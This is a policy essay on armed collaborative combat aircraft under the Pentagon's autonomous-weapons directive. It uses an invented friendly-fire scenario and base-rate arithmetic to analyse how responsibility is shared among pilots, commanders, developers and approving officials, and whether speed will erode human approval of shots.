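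Congress may write some of the rules into law. A Senate committee's draft defence act would require the military to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and to keep a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not finished the act by mid-November (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

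### When would a CCA count as autonomous?

How much review an armed CCA needs depends on who selects its targets. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. The table applies these definitions to some possible orders.

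| Order to a CCA | Probable status | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack that aircraft" | Semi-autonomous | No |
| "Attack that flight of four" | Semi-autonomous, even if the software chooses when to fire | No |
| "Attack any enemy fighter in this area" | Autonomous | Yes |
| "Shoot down any missile fired at my jet" | Autonomous, under supervision | Probably not, because of an exemption for defending crewed platforms |
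| "Search this area", given to an unarmed CCA | Outside the directive | No |

A CCA that can select targets on its own needs the extra review even if pilots normally select them. Three senior officials must approve the aircraft before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

It is not publicly known whether any CCA has gone through this process. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The Pentagon later declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

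The definitions could allow a busy pilot to approve a target with little thought. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank targets, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. If a CCA recommends a target and the pilot presses "approve" two seconds later, the pilot has formally selected it. The directive requires an interface that supports informed decisions, but it sets no minimum time for making one. A CCA could therefore avoid the senior review even if its pilot only glanced at a symbol before approving the target.

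### What officials have and haven't promised

The Air Force has committed to having a human decide on every weapon release. This is stricter than the directive, which would allow an autonomous CCA that passed its reviews, so officials could drop the commitment without first changing the directive.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to describe a shift towards AI that starts actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Neither statement was specifically about CCA.

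Officials don't appear to have said publicly whether the person who approves a CCA's shot must be the lead, what that person must see first, how long an approval lasts, or whether one approval could cover several missiles. If a pilot approves an attack on a flight of four and a friendly jet then flies into the middle of it, the answers could determine whether anyone gets another chance to stop the attack.

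### A missile hits a friendly jet

Suppose a lead is directing two armed CCA at dusk. An enemy attack an hour earlier damaged several friendly jets, and some are flying home with broken friend-or-foe identification (IFF). One CCA detects an aircraft 40 kilometres away that doesn't answer its IFF challenge. The software marks the aircraft as hostile and recommends an attack. The lead has eight seconds before the CCA loses its firing position, and asking a battle manager to confirm the target would take fifteen. The lead approves, and the missile kills a friendly pilot.

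Suppose also that the developer's tests covered many aircraft that didn't answer an IFF challenge. The software marked 95% of the enemy ones as hostile, but also 30% of the friendly ones. That looked tolerable because only one silent aircraft in 100 was friendly in the tests. On the evening of the attack, one in five was. The share of "hostile" labels that were wrong is:

- **In the tests:** (0.01 × 0.30) ÷ (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3%
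- **That evening:** (0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 7.3%

The label had become about 23 times as likely to be wrong, although the software hadn't changed. Four people could have acted differently.

| Person | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | IFF sometimes fails, and the display gave no reason for the label | Refuse the shot, or ask for confirmation and probably lose it |
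| Commander | Damaged jets were coming home without IFF | Require confirmation of every target, or forbid CCA attacks along the route home |
| Developer | The software mislabelled 30% of silent friendly jets | Fix it, warn the users, or show on the display that the label depended on a missing reply |
| Approving official | The tests included very few silent friendly jets | Demand more tests, or approve the software only where friendly IFF was working |

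The developer knew how often the software made this mistake, and the commander knew that it had become more dangerous, but the lead who pressed the button knew neither.

### Blame without control

Critics of this arrangement argue that it makes the pilot responsible in name only. People usually deserve blame for a mistake if they had enough information to recognise it and a fair chance to avoid it. The lead had only a symbol to go on and eight seconds to decide. Refusing wasn't obviously safer, because the label was right more than nine times out of ten and an enemy left alone might have killed someone.

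Blaming the lead could also leave the danger in place. If investigators conclude that the pilot should have been more careful, the next pilot may face the same label with the same hidden weakness. The British inquiry into the 2003 downing of a Tornado by a Patriot missile was more useful because it looked beyond the crew to their training, equipment and rules.

Even on this argument, some pilots who follow bad advice deserve blame. If the display had shown "no IFF reply, possibly friendly" and the lead had had a minute to check, approving the shot without asking would have been careless. The lead would also deserve blame for ignoring an instruction to confirm every target that evening. But the log would read "approved" in these cases and in the original one, so investigators would need to know what the display showed and for how long.

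### Responsibility for earlier choices

The usual reply is that people can control a weapon without controlling the last few seconds of an attack. A commander who decides where a CCA may attack, what it may attack and who must confirm the attack has made a real decision about the use of force. The directive supports this view by assigning duties to developers, commanders and approving officials as well as operators.

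In this case, the most important earlier decision was whether to require confirmation. Suppose that a fifteen-second check always identifies the target correctly, but that an enemy has a 5% chance of killing a friendly pilot during the delay. If every aircraft has one person aboard and every missile hits, the expected number of friendly deaths per 100 decisions is:

| Conditions | Fire at once | Check first |
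|---|---|---|
| As in the tests | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| That evening | 7.3 | 4.6 |

Firing at once was the better rule in test conditions, but checking first was better that evening. A lead couldn't work this out in eight seconds. The commander had an hour and could have changed the rule if the developer had passed on the 30% figure.

So the reply succeeds here, and most of the responsibility belongs to people outside the cockpit. The commander should answer for leaving the rule unchanged if the developer reported the weakness clearly, but the developer bears much more of the blame if it hid the weakness in an appendix. The approving official should have made sure that the warning reached commanders, because approving software for general use also means accepting the conditions in which it performs badly.

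When four people share responsibility, there is a danger that none of them will accept it. The developer can point to the official's approval, the official to the commander's rules, and the commander to the pilot's decision. Rep. Don Bacon said in 2025 that the Defense Department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

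An October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some reason for that concern. The GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is how an official would learn that conditions no longer resembled the tests. The office responsible for the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, Military Times reported.

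Outsiders may not be able to fill this gap. The June memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with external regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. This usefully gives responsibility to people who can change the orders, but it also means that the organisation that approved the software would judge whether the approval was a mistake.

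### Will speed push people out?

Some critics expect human approval to become a formality and then disappear. If pilots accept 99 recommendations out of 100 and sometimes lose a fight while deciding, commanders will face pressure to remove the step. Each change may look reasonable by itself. Pilots might first approve attacks on a group of aircraft instead of one, then on any aircraft in an area. Later, the software might be allowed to fire unless the pilot objects, which the pilot wouldn't have time to do at close range.

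Another worry is that air forces will try to speed up the pilots instead. They have already given pilots stimulants to stay alert on long missions, and might later offer drugs or implants meant to speed up decisions. A pilot whose career depends on directing CCA may not feel free to refuse. Faster pilots wouldn't necessarily be safer. If an enhancement cut the time a pilot needs to decide from ten seconds to eight, and planners then cut the time allowed by the same two seconds, the pilot would have taken the medical risk without gaining any time to think.

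Defenders of faster systems answer that waiting for a person can also kill people. In test conditions, checking every target would have led to nearly five more deaths per 100 decisions than firing at once. A rule that always requires a check may protect commanders from blame for friendly fire while exposing their pilots to the enemy. Their case is strongest when a missile is approaching a crewed jet, because nobody is aboard the missile and a late decision is useless. Even then, the software has to identify the missile correctly, and the Patriot crew in 2003 fired because they mistook their target for one.

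The figures for that evening weaken the defenders' case, because firing faster would have killed more friendly pilots than it saved. So neither side can settle the matter with one rule for all fights. Letting a CCA fire without a separate check is easier to justify where planners know there are no friendly aircraft, and much harder to justify across a route that damaged jets are using to get home. Someone also has to be responsible for noticing when damaged jets start flying home through an area that had been clear.

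### How blame affects reliance

Pilots may avoid a system they trust if they expect to take the blame for its errors. In the earlier example, a check counted as a loss of 2 and an uncaught error as a loss of 100, so advice that was right 99% of the time wasn't worth checking. Suppose the pilot also expects an uncaught error to end their career, and counts this as a further loss of 150. The expected loss from not checking rises from 1 to 0.01 × 250 = 2.5, so the pilot will check every time, even though their trust in the software is perfectly calibrated.

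Excusing pilots completely would create the opposite problem. A pilot who knows that "the software recommended it" will end any investigation might count an error as a loss of only 30. If the advice is right 95% of the time, the pilot's expected loss is then 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. That gives them little personal reason to check advice that was worth checking before.

Uncertainty about who would be blamed could lead some pilots in a squadron to assume the worst and refuse most recommendations, and others to assume the developer would take the blame and accept more of them. A lead couldn't tell from the software's error rate how another pilot would use it.

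Air forces could reduce the uncertainty by deciding before a flight which checks the pilot must make and which risks the commander has accepted. In the invented case, an order might have read: "Attack on the CCA's label alone only north of this line; south of it, confirm first." The lead following that order and the commander who signed it would each know what they had to answer for. After an accident, recordings of the display and the software's inputs would show whether each had kept to it.
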